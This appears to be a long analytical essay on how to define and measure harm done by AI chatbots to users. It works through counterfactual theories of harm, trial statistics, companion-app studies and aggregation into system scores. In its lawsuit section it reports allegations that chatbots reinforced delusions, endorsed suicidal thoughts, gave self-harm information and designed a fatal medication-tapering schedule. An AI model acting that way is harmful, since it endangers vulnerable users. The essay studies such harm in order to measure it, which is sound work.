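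If we hold fixed that Bob's car never hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence. Steering into the fence therefore harmed him by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It did not strictly harm him, because if we hold nothing fixed and the car had not steered, he would have hit the vehicle and ended up at 0. The manufacturer can therefore say that the car harmed Bob and was justified in doing so. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the vehicle and escaped unhurt. If he is right and the model includes an alert as an option, the car did strictly harm him. We can't settle this dispute with the definition alone, but we can use it to see that the two sides disagree about what the car could have done.

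Here are the five users' scores, with a default of 300 for each.

| User | Simple comparison | Harm | Strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cruel reply) | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| B (fatal advice) | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| C (lost half of a windfall) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| D (warning about a symptom) | −226 | 14 | 0 |
| E (fatal advice, would have died anyway) | 0 | 300 | 300 |

C scores 0 because a total of 500 is above the default. If C was entitled to expect the whole windfall, the default is 600 and the score is 100. D is in the same position as Bob in the car. The warning harmed D, since D would have done better with the treatment and without the fear. It did not strictly harm D, because D would have died without the warning. If the system could have given the gentler warning and left D with 293, the strict harm is 293 − 286 = 7.

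Beckers and colleagues leave H3 out when they measure harm because they think it rarely matters. It would matter a great deal for chatbots, because honest bad news often benefits people by getting them to see someone else who can help. Without H3, the score includes the fear the news causes but not this benefit.

### Two treatments, four sets of figures

The two definitions give different figures for how many patients are harmed by the two medical treatments, each of which leaves 20% of patients dead. Richens and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms 16% and treatment 2 harms 20%. Their definition changes both the causal test and the comparison, and separating the two changes shows how each affects the figures. Each cell gives the figure for treatment 1, then treatment 2.

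| Causal test | Compared with no treatment | Compared with every alternative |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | 0% and 10% | 16% and 16% |
| Actual causation | 0% and 20% | 16% and 20% |

If the baseline is no treatment, the but-for test excludes half of the deaths from treatment 2, because the disease would have killed those patients anyway. Under the actual-causation test, the treatment caused all of the deaths, including those in which it preempted the disease.

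The 16% for treatment 1 are the patients who die after receiving it but would have survived treatment 2. Another 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. The disease kills them after treatment 1, whichever facts the comparison holds fixed, and the drug kills them after treatment 2. These patients account for the whole difference between 16% and 20%.

Beckers and colleagues defend the wider comparison by pointing out that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody causes no harm. They conclude that the doctor would prefer doing nothing to treatment 2. That follows if the doctor only minimises harm, but Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm, weighted by λ, from expected utility. With survival in percentage points, no treatment scores 50 and treatment 2 scores 80 − 10λ, so doing nothing scores higher only if λ is above 3.

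Richens and colleagues reply that medicine doesn't normally call a drug harmful because another drug would have worked better. A drug that cures 60% of patients and injures none is less effective than one that cures 80%, but few patients would say it harmed them. This is a good objection to the 16% figure, but it doesn't apply to the 20% figure, because a patient killed by treatment 2 dies of the treatment even if the disease would have killed them later.

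### The drowning soldier

The definition by Beckers and colleagues allows any set of facts to be held fixed, so it sometimes counts too much as harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

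The soldier was going to die whatever the officer did. The first sharpshooter did not fire, however, and if we hold that fixed and suppose that the officer attempts the rescue, the second sharpshooter doesn't fire either and the soldier lives. So by AC2 the officer's inaction caused the death, and by H1 and H2 it harmed the soldier. It even counts as strict harm, since the soldier would have been no worse off with a rescue attempt. Richens and colleagues think this is plainly wrong, because the outcome used in the comparison could never have happened.

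Beckers and colleagues reply that this is a problem for theories of causation in general. They describe an officer deciding whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone. One soldier will obey, and the other is a spy who will do the opposite, so the victim dies either way. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death if he gives the order, but much less right if he doesn't, although the causal structure is the same. One common solution is to let norms affect judgments about causation, since ordering a killing is a different kind of act from not ordering one. Beckers and colleagues set the problem aside because it isn't specific to harm.

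They are right about where the problem comes from, but an evaluator still needs a number for the harm. Suppose a chatbot fails to tell a user with chest pain to go to hospital, and the user dies at home. If the chatbot had told them to go, they would have died in a crash on an icy road. If the evaluator holds fixed that no crash occurred, the chatbot's silence deprived the user of the rest of their life, whereas on the simple comparison it deprived them of almost nothing. If the evaluator uses norms to decide between these answers, they are making much the same kind of judgment as someone who chooses paths.

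The two groups also disagree about a theft when someone else repays the victim. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob's account and Eve replaces it out of pity. Bob ends up no worse off than his default, so Beckers and colleagues find no harm. Richens and colleagues think that Alice's theft harmed him and Eve's gift benefited him. Beckers and colleagues answer that this confuses harm with blame, and that harm is morally neutral and can be caused by forest fires as well as people. Their answer seems better for a measure of welfare, provided that a separate conduct score records the theft.

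Checking every set of facts can also be impractical, because the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Richens and colleagues argue that this rules out most machine learning applications. Beckers and colleagues expect many useful models to be small. That may well be true of a model of one user's death, but a model of everything that affects someone's mood over a year would be large.

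### Deaths with several causes

Few real deaths are as simple as E's. Suppose a user loses 300 points by dying, and the death has two causes, a chatbot's advice and something else.

| How the causes combine | Simple comparison, for the advice | With actual causation, for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both were needed | 300 | 300 |
| The advice killed the user before the other cause could | 0 | 300 |
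| Both operated at once, and either was enough | 0 | 0 alone, 300 for the two together |

An illness and bad advice about treating it may both be necessary for a user's loss. If the loss is 300, each cause scores 300, and the scores add up to 600. Each score measures how much difference one cause made, so the scores are not shares of the loss.

The last row covers a less familiar case, in which a user takes two fatal doses together, one on a chatbot's advice and one on a website's. The website's dose actually happened, so if we hold it fixed and remove the chatbot's, the user still dies. Neither dose passes AC2 alone, but the two together do, and AC3 allows the pair because removing just one would not have saved the user. Holding facts fixed therefore solves preemption but not overdetermination, and someone still has to decide how much of the 300 to count against the chatbot.

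If E would have found the website ten weeks later, the simple comparison gives 10 × 3 = 30, while holding the website fixed still gives 300. Holding the back-up cause fixed leads to absurd results in cases of death, because everyone would eventually have died of something else. Suppose bad advice kills a 95-year-old who would otherwise have had two more years at +3 a week, a loss of 312. Old age did not in fact kill them, and if that is held fixed, they could have lived another sixty years, which makes the loss 9,360. The default utility prevents this, since a default of two more good years caps the score at 312. But to set that default, an evaluator has to know roughly how long such a person would have lived, which is the kind of information the simple comparison uses.

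Chatbot evaluators could reasonably report E's death as both 0 on the simple comparison and 300 with the website held fixed. The 0 helps predict how many lives a better chatbot would save while the website stays online. The 300 records what the chatbot did, and it keeps two careless sources from each being excused because the other would have caused the same harm.

### Causation in the lawsuits

Courts now face these questions in lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves. One of the suits concerns Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. According to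 McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT caused both his mental illness and his death.

In a separate suit over the death of Adam Raine, who was 16, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports two of the company's grounds, which are also one party's claims. OpenAI said that Raine had told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

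Neither ground settles the matter. The referrals are evidence about the chatbot's conduct, and a chatbot could refer someone to help many times and still say something that contributes to their death. The earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that Raine would have died without ChatGPT, but they are a back-up cause only if they would actually have led to his death. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, whereas E's website was certain to kill E that evening.

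California juries generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. This usually includes a but-for test, since conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Courts make an exception when two independent causes operate together and either would have been enough, so the law can hold someone responsible in cases of overdetermination where neither cause alone satisfies AC2. E's death doesn't fit the exception neatly, because the website never acted. A lawyer for E's family might argue instead that the harm was E's death at that particular hour, which would not have happened without the system's answer. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the chain of causation.

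*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend heavily on causation and the facts of each case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an example from October 2026, in which a woman's parents accuse ChatGPT of designing a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If that is true, her epilepsy and the schedule may both have been necessary for her death, and the but-for test would count both as causes. The harder questions would be whether she followed the schedule and whether she would have cut her dose without it.

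*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints filed on October 13 and 14, eight of them by state attorneys general. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs. The lawyers expect the new San Francisco cases to join the coordinated ones. As of mid-October 2026, no court was reported to have found that ChatGPT caused a user's death.

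Even when courts decide, their answers may differ from a harm score. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a user who died had a 40% chance of surviving without the chatbot, a court applying the but-for test should find that the plaintiff has not proved causation. An evaluator using expected values would count 40% of the user's lost life as harm.

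## Estimating harm from trials and records

Evaluators have to estimate a figure like that 40%, because nobody can observe the same user over the same period both with and without a chatbot. Taking the chatbot away after a month of use doesn't solve this, because the user starts the second month in whatever condition the first one left them.

A randomised trial uses people without the system to estimate what would have happened to its users if they hadn't had it. Researchers assign the system at random, so the two groups are alike on average at the start, and the difference between them afterwards estimates the system's average effect. That average combines the people the system harmed with the people it helped, and researchers can't tell them apart from the trial results.

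### How many users a system harmed

Suppose 90% of the users in a trial do well without the system and 88% do well with it. Every user belongs to one of four groups, but nobody can tell which one.

| Group | Without the system | With the system | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | Does well | Does well | a |
| Harmed | Does well | Does badly | h |
| Helped | Does badly | Does well | b |
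| Badly off either way | Does badly | Does badly | d |

The trial gives two equations, a + h = 90% and a + b = 88%. Subtracting one from the other gives h − b = 2%, so the system harmed at least 2% of users. Everyone it harmed is also among the 12% who do badly with it, so it harmed at most 12%. In general, if P₀ is the share who do well without the system and P₁ the share who do well with it,

max(0, P₀ − P₁) ≤ h ≤ min(P₀, 1 − P₁).

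*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives the matching formula for the share helped. Both ends of the range are possible. If the system harmed 2% of users, it helped nobody. If it harmed 12%, it helped the 10% who would have done badly without it. A bigger trial wouldn't narrow the range, because these limits apply even when the 90% and the 88% are exactly right. For a product with a million users, the number harmed could be anywhere from 20,000 to 120,000.

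Mueller and Pearl also describe a trial with an average effect of zero, in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might have no effect on anyone's survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieved pain, everyone could happily take it in the first case, but in the second many people would want to avoid it unless their pain was unbearable.

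### Assumptions that narrow the range

If the system helps nobody, b is 0 and the share harmed is exactly 2%. It is hard to believe that a chatbot helps nobody, and the trial can't test that assumption. If doing well with the system is unrelated to doing well without it, the share harmed is 0.90 × 0.12 = 10.8%. That assumption isn't very plausible either, because someone with a steady job and a supportive family will probably do well in both cases. If the two outcomes tend to go together, the share harmed is at most 10.8%, which is only a small improvement on the upper limit of 12%.

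Dividing users into groups can raise the lower limit. Suppose half the users are teenagers, of whom 86% do well without the system and 80% with it. For adults, the figures are 94% and 96%. The overall results are still 90% and 88%, but the system harmed at least 6% of the teenagers, which is 3% of all users. The upper limit stays at 12%.

Mueller and Pearl mainly propose adding records of what people do when they can choose. In their invented example, 49% of men with a deadly disease survive with a drug in a trial, and 21% survive without it. By the formula, between 0% and 21% of all men would die with the drug but live without it. In a survey of men who are free to choose, 70% take the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both among those who take it and among those who don't. The two zeros in the table follow from the other numbers.

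| Men | Share of all men | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 49% | 21% |

Among all men, 21% survive without the drug, and survivors among the men who avoid it account for all of that (0.3 × 70% = 21%). So none of the men who choose the drug would have survived without it. By the same reasoning, none of the men who avoid it would have survived with it. The drug therefore saves 0.7 × 70% = 49% of men and kills 0.3 × 70% = 21%. Women have almost identical trial results, but their survey results imply that the drug kills none of them.

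The calculation assumes that the trial and the survey draw on the same population, and that people respond to a treatment in the same way whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the second assumption, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations of its own. That assumption looks especially doubtful for AI companions, since someone who seeks one out after a divorce may respond quite differently from someone whom researchers pay to talk to it.

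### The dispute in medicine

Mueller and Pearl want doctors and patients to use the share harmed when they make decisions. A man who knows only that the drug raises survival by 28 points will take it, but he might hesitate if he also knew it kills one man in five. Beckers and colleagues interpret the proposal as a special case of Richens and colleagues' harm penalty, under which a doctor gives a treatment only if the share helped is more than 1 + λ times the share harmed, where λ is the degree of harm aversion. Standard practice sets λ at 0, which amounts to comparing death rates.

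Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object that if policy-makers give harm extra weight, more people will generally die. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, so a policy-maker who has to treat all men alike would withhold it if λ were above 49/21 − 1, or about 1.33. Then 21% of men would survive instead of 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud also object that patients almost never learn which of the four groups they belonged to, so nobody could check whether such a policy had reduced harm. And when the share harmed is known only within a range, the rule may give no clear answer, so the analyst has to choose another rule to break the tie. They prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers the expected outcome for patients with the same known characteristics. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without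 Counterfactuals*, call Pearl and his collaborators' approach "dangerously misguided".

Mueller and Pearl replied that only their approach detects the danger to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, show that this is mistaken. Doctors can ask men whether they would choose the drug and group them by their answers. The drug raises the death rate by 70 points among men who would avoid it and lowers the rate by 70 points among men who would choose it. An ordinary comparison of death rates within each group therefore reveals the danger and which men face it. If doctors let men choose, 70% survive.

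They also prove that researchers can conclude from trial data that a treatment harmed somebody exactly when the data show that it did harm on average. If researchers add data on people's own choices, they can conclude this exactly when the treatment did harm on average in at least one of two groups, those who would choose it and those who would avoid it. Researchers can calculate the exact share harmed only in extreme cases. With trial data alone, everyone in one arm must have the same outcome. In Mueller and Pearl's example, which also uses data on choices, the calculation is possible for men because they are certain to die if they don't get their own choice.

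This seems to settle whether doctors need to know the share of patients harmed to detect harm, but not how much harm there was. In the trial where 10% of patients die in each arm, neither method detects any harm, yet the drug may have killed as many as 10% of patients. A doctor who only wants to save as many people as possible can ignore that possibility, but an evaluator measuring harm can't. The most defensible report would give the average effect and the whole range of possible values for the share harmed.

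### Systems that limit estimated harm

Some engineers have nevertheless built systems that keep the estimated share below a chosen limit. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that helps an expert classify something, such as a skin condition, by ruling out some options and requiring the expert to choose from the rest. The software can raise accuracy, but it does harm when an expert who would have been right without it gets the answer wrong.

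Suppose experts working alone get 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the software would have ruled out the correct answer in 20 of those 900. Straitouri and colleagues first assume that removing wrong options never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Under that assumption, the software causes harm in exactly those 20 cases, or 2% of the total, and its designers can work this out before anyone uses it. No experiment can check the assumption, because it compares the answers the same expert would give to the same case with and without the software.

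Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, testable by experiment, that removing wrong options never lowers experts' average success rate. Some experts might then do worse with a shorter list, if at least as many do better. If the software keeps the correct answer in 80 of the 100 cases that the experts got wrong alone, at most 80 cases can improve, so at most 80 others can get worse. The estimate becomes a range from 2% to 10%. In tests on people's real predictions, they found that stricter limits on harm lowered accuracy somewhat.

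The treatment policies that Li and colleagues trained on synthetic HIV patients rely on stronger assumptions. The records must include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the result. The policies also require an assumed value for ρ, the correlation between how a patient does on one treatment and how the same patient would have done on the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ρ can't be determined from data, and recommend trying several values.

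The estimated harm rate depends heavily on ρ, the assumed correlation between a patient's results under the treatment and under the alternative. Suppose the treatment is better by 1 point on average, and results on each have a standard deviation of 2 points. By the formula, the estimated share of patients harmed is 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5, 13% if ρ is 0.9, and 0% if ρ is 1. In the HIV study, the policy trained with a moderate penalty has a harm rate of 8.1% if ρ is 0 and 11.3% if ρ is 1. The reported rate for the policy that ignored harm is the same for every value of ρ, although by the formula it should change too. So the results probably don't show the full effect of the assumption.

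For a chatbot, the assumption about records would be harder to defend, because people's reasons for opening an app late at night affect how they feel the next day but seldom appear in its logs.

### A month with relationship-seeking AI

Trials with real users avoid that problem because participants are randomly assigned to different versions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who began, 91% stayed to the end. The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, with its internal activity adjusted to increase or decrease relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming feelings or talking about itself. There were five levels, from cold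 and formal to very warm. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, with a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

This evaluation measured welfare, unlike those that use simulated users. Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being before and after the month. The warmer and colder versions had the same average effect on emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations and a margin of error of 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04, also not significant. People felt a little better immediately after talking to a warmer version, but this advantage shrank over the month.

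These are good reasons to think the average difference was small. They don't show that few people were worse off, since gains for some users could have offset losses for others. The comparison is also between warm and cold chatbots, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether participants would have been better off with neither.

Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with participants in a second trial, who had talked to the chatbot only once. The politics group did better than these participants, while the emotional group did about the same, which suggests that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than causing direct harm. However, participants weren't randomly assigned between the two trials,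 so this comparison is weaker evidence.

The most worrying result is that 23% of participants became sadder each week about the conversations ending while they enjoyed the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of dependency forming. It was more common with the warmer versions, with a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning one additional case for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one.

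The name is misleading because the number comes from a difference between two group averages. One in 23 is about 4.3%, and the reported odds imply that the pattern appeared in roughly 21% of people with cold versions and 25% of people with warm ones. By the formula for the share harmed, warmth caused the pattern in at least 4% and at most 25% of people, and prevented it in up to 21%. It is also unclear whether the pattern is a harm. Someone who misses a chatbot they no longer much enjoy may come to harm later, but the questionnaires showed no average loss of welfare from the warmer versions within the month.

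### A year on Character.AI

Four weeks may be too short for the harms that people worry about most. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Americans who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them answered a second survey an average of 12 months later. Both surveys measured how much the app was part of people's lives, how far they used it for company, how much they told it about themselves, and aspects of their well-being such as life satisfaction and loneliness. Only the second survey measured how much time people spent with others in person.

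Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct association between heavier initial use and well-being a year later, but they did find an indirect one. People who used the app heavily at first tended to keep doing so, and people who used it heavily at the second survey had lower well-being than expected from their earlier answers. Multiplying the two associations gives an effect of about −0.03 standard deviations of well-being per standard deviation of initial use. The heavier users also spent less time with other people, which accounted for most of the link with well-being.

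Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with companions displacing human company. They may be right, but the same results would appear if having less human company led people to use companions more. The figures for later use, time with others and later well-being all come from the same survey. A user whose relationship ended in the tenth month might by the twelfth be unhappy, see fewer people and talk to the app every night, without the app having caused any of it. The study has no group randomly assigned to go without the app, so it can't identify even the average effect, let alone the share of users harmed.

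Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Nearly 63% of participants (743 people) didn't return, mainly because their accounts on the recruitment site were no longer active. Those who used the app most at the start were less likely to come back, and those with lower well-being were more likely to. Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences statistically, but the correction can't account for what happened to people after the first survey. The study would have counted anyone who died after that survey the same way as someone who lost interest in online surveys.

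### Why deaths escape trials

Death is the largest harm that an evaluator could miss, and ordinary trials are far too small to detect it. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 would die by suicide in a given year without a chatbot, and 2 in 10,000 with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the two death rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.0002,

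n = 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.00000001 ≈ 235,000.

Each group would need about 235,000 people for a full year, and the result would depend on about 24 deaths in one group and 47 in the other. A one-month trial would need about 2.8 million people per group. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 deaths per 10,000 people over a year would take over 16 million per group.

A small trial with no deaths doesn't show that a product is safe. If none of 2,000 participants die, the true rate could still be as high as 15 per 10,000. For a product with 100 million users, even one extra death per 10,000 users a year would mean 10,000 extra deaths a year. Trials also tend to make the product safer than it normally is, because researchers monitor participants and step in when someone is in danger, as the Therabot team did.

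A trial can instead measure something more common that often comes before the death. If serious suicidal thoughts rose from 5% of users to 6%, a trial with about 8,200 people per group could detect the increase. But the substitute measure and the death rate can move in different directions. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of the drugs raised the death rate. Similarly, a chatbot might comfort most people who have suicidal thoughts and still give a few of them information that makes an attempt more lethal.

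Researchers could follow millions of people at little cost if a company linked its usage data to hospital and death records, with users' consent and strict privacy protection. But people turn to chatbots when they are already in trouble, so users might die more often than non-users even if the chatbot saved lives. Companies could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which users get an update first. Researchers could then use the records to check whether deaths rose or fell compared with the previous model. This question is narrower than whether people are better off with no chatbot, but data from hundreds of thousands of users per group could answer it.

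Incident reports, including lawsuits, may contain months of messages and show in detail how a reply could have contributed to a death, which a table of death rates can't do. But they don't show how often this happens. If a product has 10 million users and the annual suicide rate is 1 per 10,000, about 1,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it in the week before they died. Reports also miss deaths when no relative finds the conversation.

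None of the statistical methods would detect the harm to user E. Trials estimate the simple comparison, so if the website is available to everyone, people like E die in both groups and the difference between the groups is zero. Only a close study of E's case could show that the system's answer killed E.

### Whether there is a fact to estimate

All these methods assume that there is a fact about how each user would have fared otherwise, even if nobody can discover it. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh denies this for most ordinary cases of harm. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), he argues that in these cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that they would not have been. If he is right, the counterfactual comparative account goes wrong in ordinary cases as well as unusual ones like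 E's.

Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, raise a similar problem based on physics. If physical processes involve real chance, as the best current theories suggest, then almost anything could have happened to user A without the cruel reply. A might have had a hundred good weeks, or gone out that evening and been hit by a car. They argue that, on the standard approach to counterfactuals, the value of any event for a person ranges from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They think the counterfactual account of harm can avoid this result only by adopting a theory that lets us ignore atypical possibilities. Such a theory would rule out the car accident, but it wouldn't help with a depressed user for whom either a good or a bad next few months would have been typical.

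One reply is to average over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. Even if there is no fact about what would have happened to A, there may be a fact about how likely each outcome was. The car accident then barely affects the average, because it was so unlikely.

It is hard to choose which numbers to compare. Suppose a user has an illness that gives them a 50% chance of dying immediately and a 50% chance of living a hundred weeks at +3. A chatbot tells them a joke, which doesn't affect the illness, and they die. Their expected welfare without the joke was 150 and their actual welfare was 0, so subtracting the second from the first gives the joke a harm score of 150. The evaluator could say that the illness would have taken the same course without the joke, but this relies on the kind of fact that Wingårdh doubts.

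Comparing expected welfare with and without the joke gives 0, as it should. But suppose bad advice gives each of 100,000 users an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and so losing 300 points. Each user gets a harm score of 0.3, whether or not they are among the roughly 100 who die from the advice. The scores total 30,000, the same as if each of the 100 deaths had scored 300. This method therefore gives the right total for a large group, but for an individual it measures the risk the system imposed, not the harm it did.

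The calculation behind the range from 2% to 12% assumes that each user belongs to one of four groups, defined by what would have happened to them, and the causal models of Richens and colleagues make a similar assumption. If Wingårdh is right that there is often no fact about what would have happened, then no figure in the range is the true one. The average effect is still well defined, because it compares how often people did well in two actual groups. Sarvet and Stensrud prefer to rely on averages for a similar reason, that nobody can confirm or deny that the four groups exist.

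## Turning individual harms into a score for a system

Suppose an evaluator knows exactly how a system affected each user. It raised the welfare of 10,000 users by 1 point each and lowered one user's by 300 points, the same loss that the fatal advice caused user B. There are at least four ways to turn these effects into a single number. The table applies them to this system and three others, leaving out unaffected users.

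| System | Effects | Net total | Total harm | Users harmed | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 gain 1, one loses 300 | +9,700 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 10,000 gain 1, 300 lose 1 | +9,700 | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| 3 | Nobody gains, one loses 300 | −300 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 4 | 10,000 gain 1, 20 lose 300 | +4,000 | 6,000 | 20 | 300 |

The net total is the same for systems 1 and 2, although system 1 killed someone and system 2 mildly inconvenienced 300 people. Total harm doesn't distinguish them either, and it also doesn't show that system 3 helped nobody. Counting the users harmed makes system 2 look 300 times worse than system 1. The worst individual loss is the same whether a system kills one person or twenty.

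Total harm and the number of users harmed also rise with a system's popularity, but an evaluator can correct for this by dividing each by the number of users. It is harder to adjust the worst loss for popularity, because a system with more users has more chances of a rare disaster.

*SHARP* (2026), a framework for scoring social harm from language models, focuses on worst-case failures rather than average behaviour and summarises harm with risk-sensitive statistics. A common one is the average loss among the worst-off 1% of users. With about 10,000 users, that group is about 100 people, so the score is 300/100 = 3 for system 1, 1 for system 2 and 6,000/100 = 60 for system 4. This is better than using only the single worst loss, but it still makes the death in system 1 look like a loss of 3 points.

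An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by publishing several numbers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions the societal risk curve, which shows how often accidents of each size happen in a year. For chatbots, a similar curve could show how many users lost at least 1 point, at least 10 and at least 100. The counts would be 1, 1 and 1 for system 1, 300, 0 and 0 for system 2, and 20, 20 and 20 for system 4. Systems 1 and 3 would still look the same, so the evaluator would have to report benefits as well.

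### Small probabilities

Before a release, nobody knows which users a system will harm, so an evaluator has to work with expected harm. In the 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues show that minimising expected harm can lead to different choices from maximising expected utility.

In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a patient can stay on a medicine that keeps them stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that either cures them (1) or kills them (0). If the patient is used to the medicine, 0.5 is a reasonable default utility. Staying on the medicine then does no harm, while the operation has an expected harm of 0.5 times the chance of death. They think this captures the idea that one shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. But even if the operation kills only one patient in a million, the medicine still does less expected harm,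 and most patients would presumably take that risk for a full cure.

They also discuss probability weighting, which replaces each probability p with a weight w(p):

weighted expected harm = sum of w(probability) × harm.

Beckers and colleagues use the example of a driverless car. On each trip, the chance of a fatal accident is 1 in a million at the speed limit and half that at 80% of the limit. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and about 0.1 at the lower speed, due to the delay. Accidents that would be fatal at either speed don't count, because the choice of speed doesn't cause them. The people in the example still want a car that drives at the limit. Beckers and colleagues can explain this by giving such tiny probabilities a weight of 0, which makes the weighted harm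 0 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed.

This explains people's choices, but it is a poor way to measure harm. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each user, giving that chance a weight of 0 means the chatbot is scored as harmless, even though it would kill about 100 people if it had 100 million users. People also give small probabilities too much weight. Beckers and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and that more people died as a result.

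Beckers and colleagues suggest that ignoring some small risks may be reasonable, because people accept risks from activities they value as part of a normal life. That may justify permitting an activity, but it doesn't reduce the number of deaths. An evaluator should therefore estimate the deaths first and leave the question of which risks are acceptable to whoever decides on the release.

### Harm concentrated on a few people

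Two systems can have the same expected harm but distribute it differently. One might be certain to make a particular person lose 300 points, while another gives each of 10,000 people a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 300. Both have an expected harm of 300, but Beckers and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people are especially troubled when one victim is singled out.

Hoda Heidari and colleagues, whose work they discuss, propose weighting probabilities in such cases, with extra weight on small ones. By itself, this extra weight makes the concentrated harm look better. If people treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 1,000, the spread-out risk has a weighted harm of 10,000 × 0.001 × 300 = 3,000, while the certain loss still has a harm of 300.

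Beckers and colleagues suggest a more direct approach for groups. The evaluator lists in advance the groups that a policy should not harm disproportionately. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a chosen amount β, the evaluator adds a penalty α to the total. Suppose a system has 10,000 users, of whom 500 are teenagers. Each teenager has a 1 in 500 chance of losing 300 points, and the adults face no risk. The expected harm is 0.6 per teenager and 0.03 per user overall, so the penalty applies if β is 0.5. A group can be as small as one person, and Beckers and colleagues mention listing every set of up to five people.

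Oddly, the penalty is the same size however far a group exceeds the limit and however many groups exceed it. It also adds unfairness to a total that is supposed to measure lost welfare. A reader would learn more from the two averages, 0.6 and 0.03, than from a total that includes α.

### Offsetting harm to one user with benefits to others

In the net total for system 1, 10,000 small gains outweigh the user's death. Beckers and colleagues illustrate the danger of this reasoning with Billy, a healthy man walking past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. Killing Billy for his organs would save all five. They argue that an agent that minimises harm would leave him alone. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking his organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

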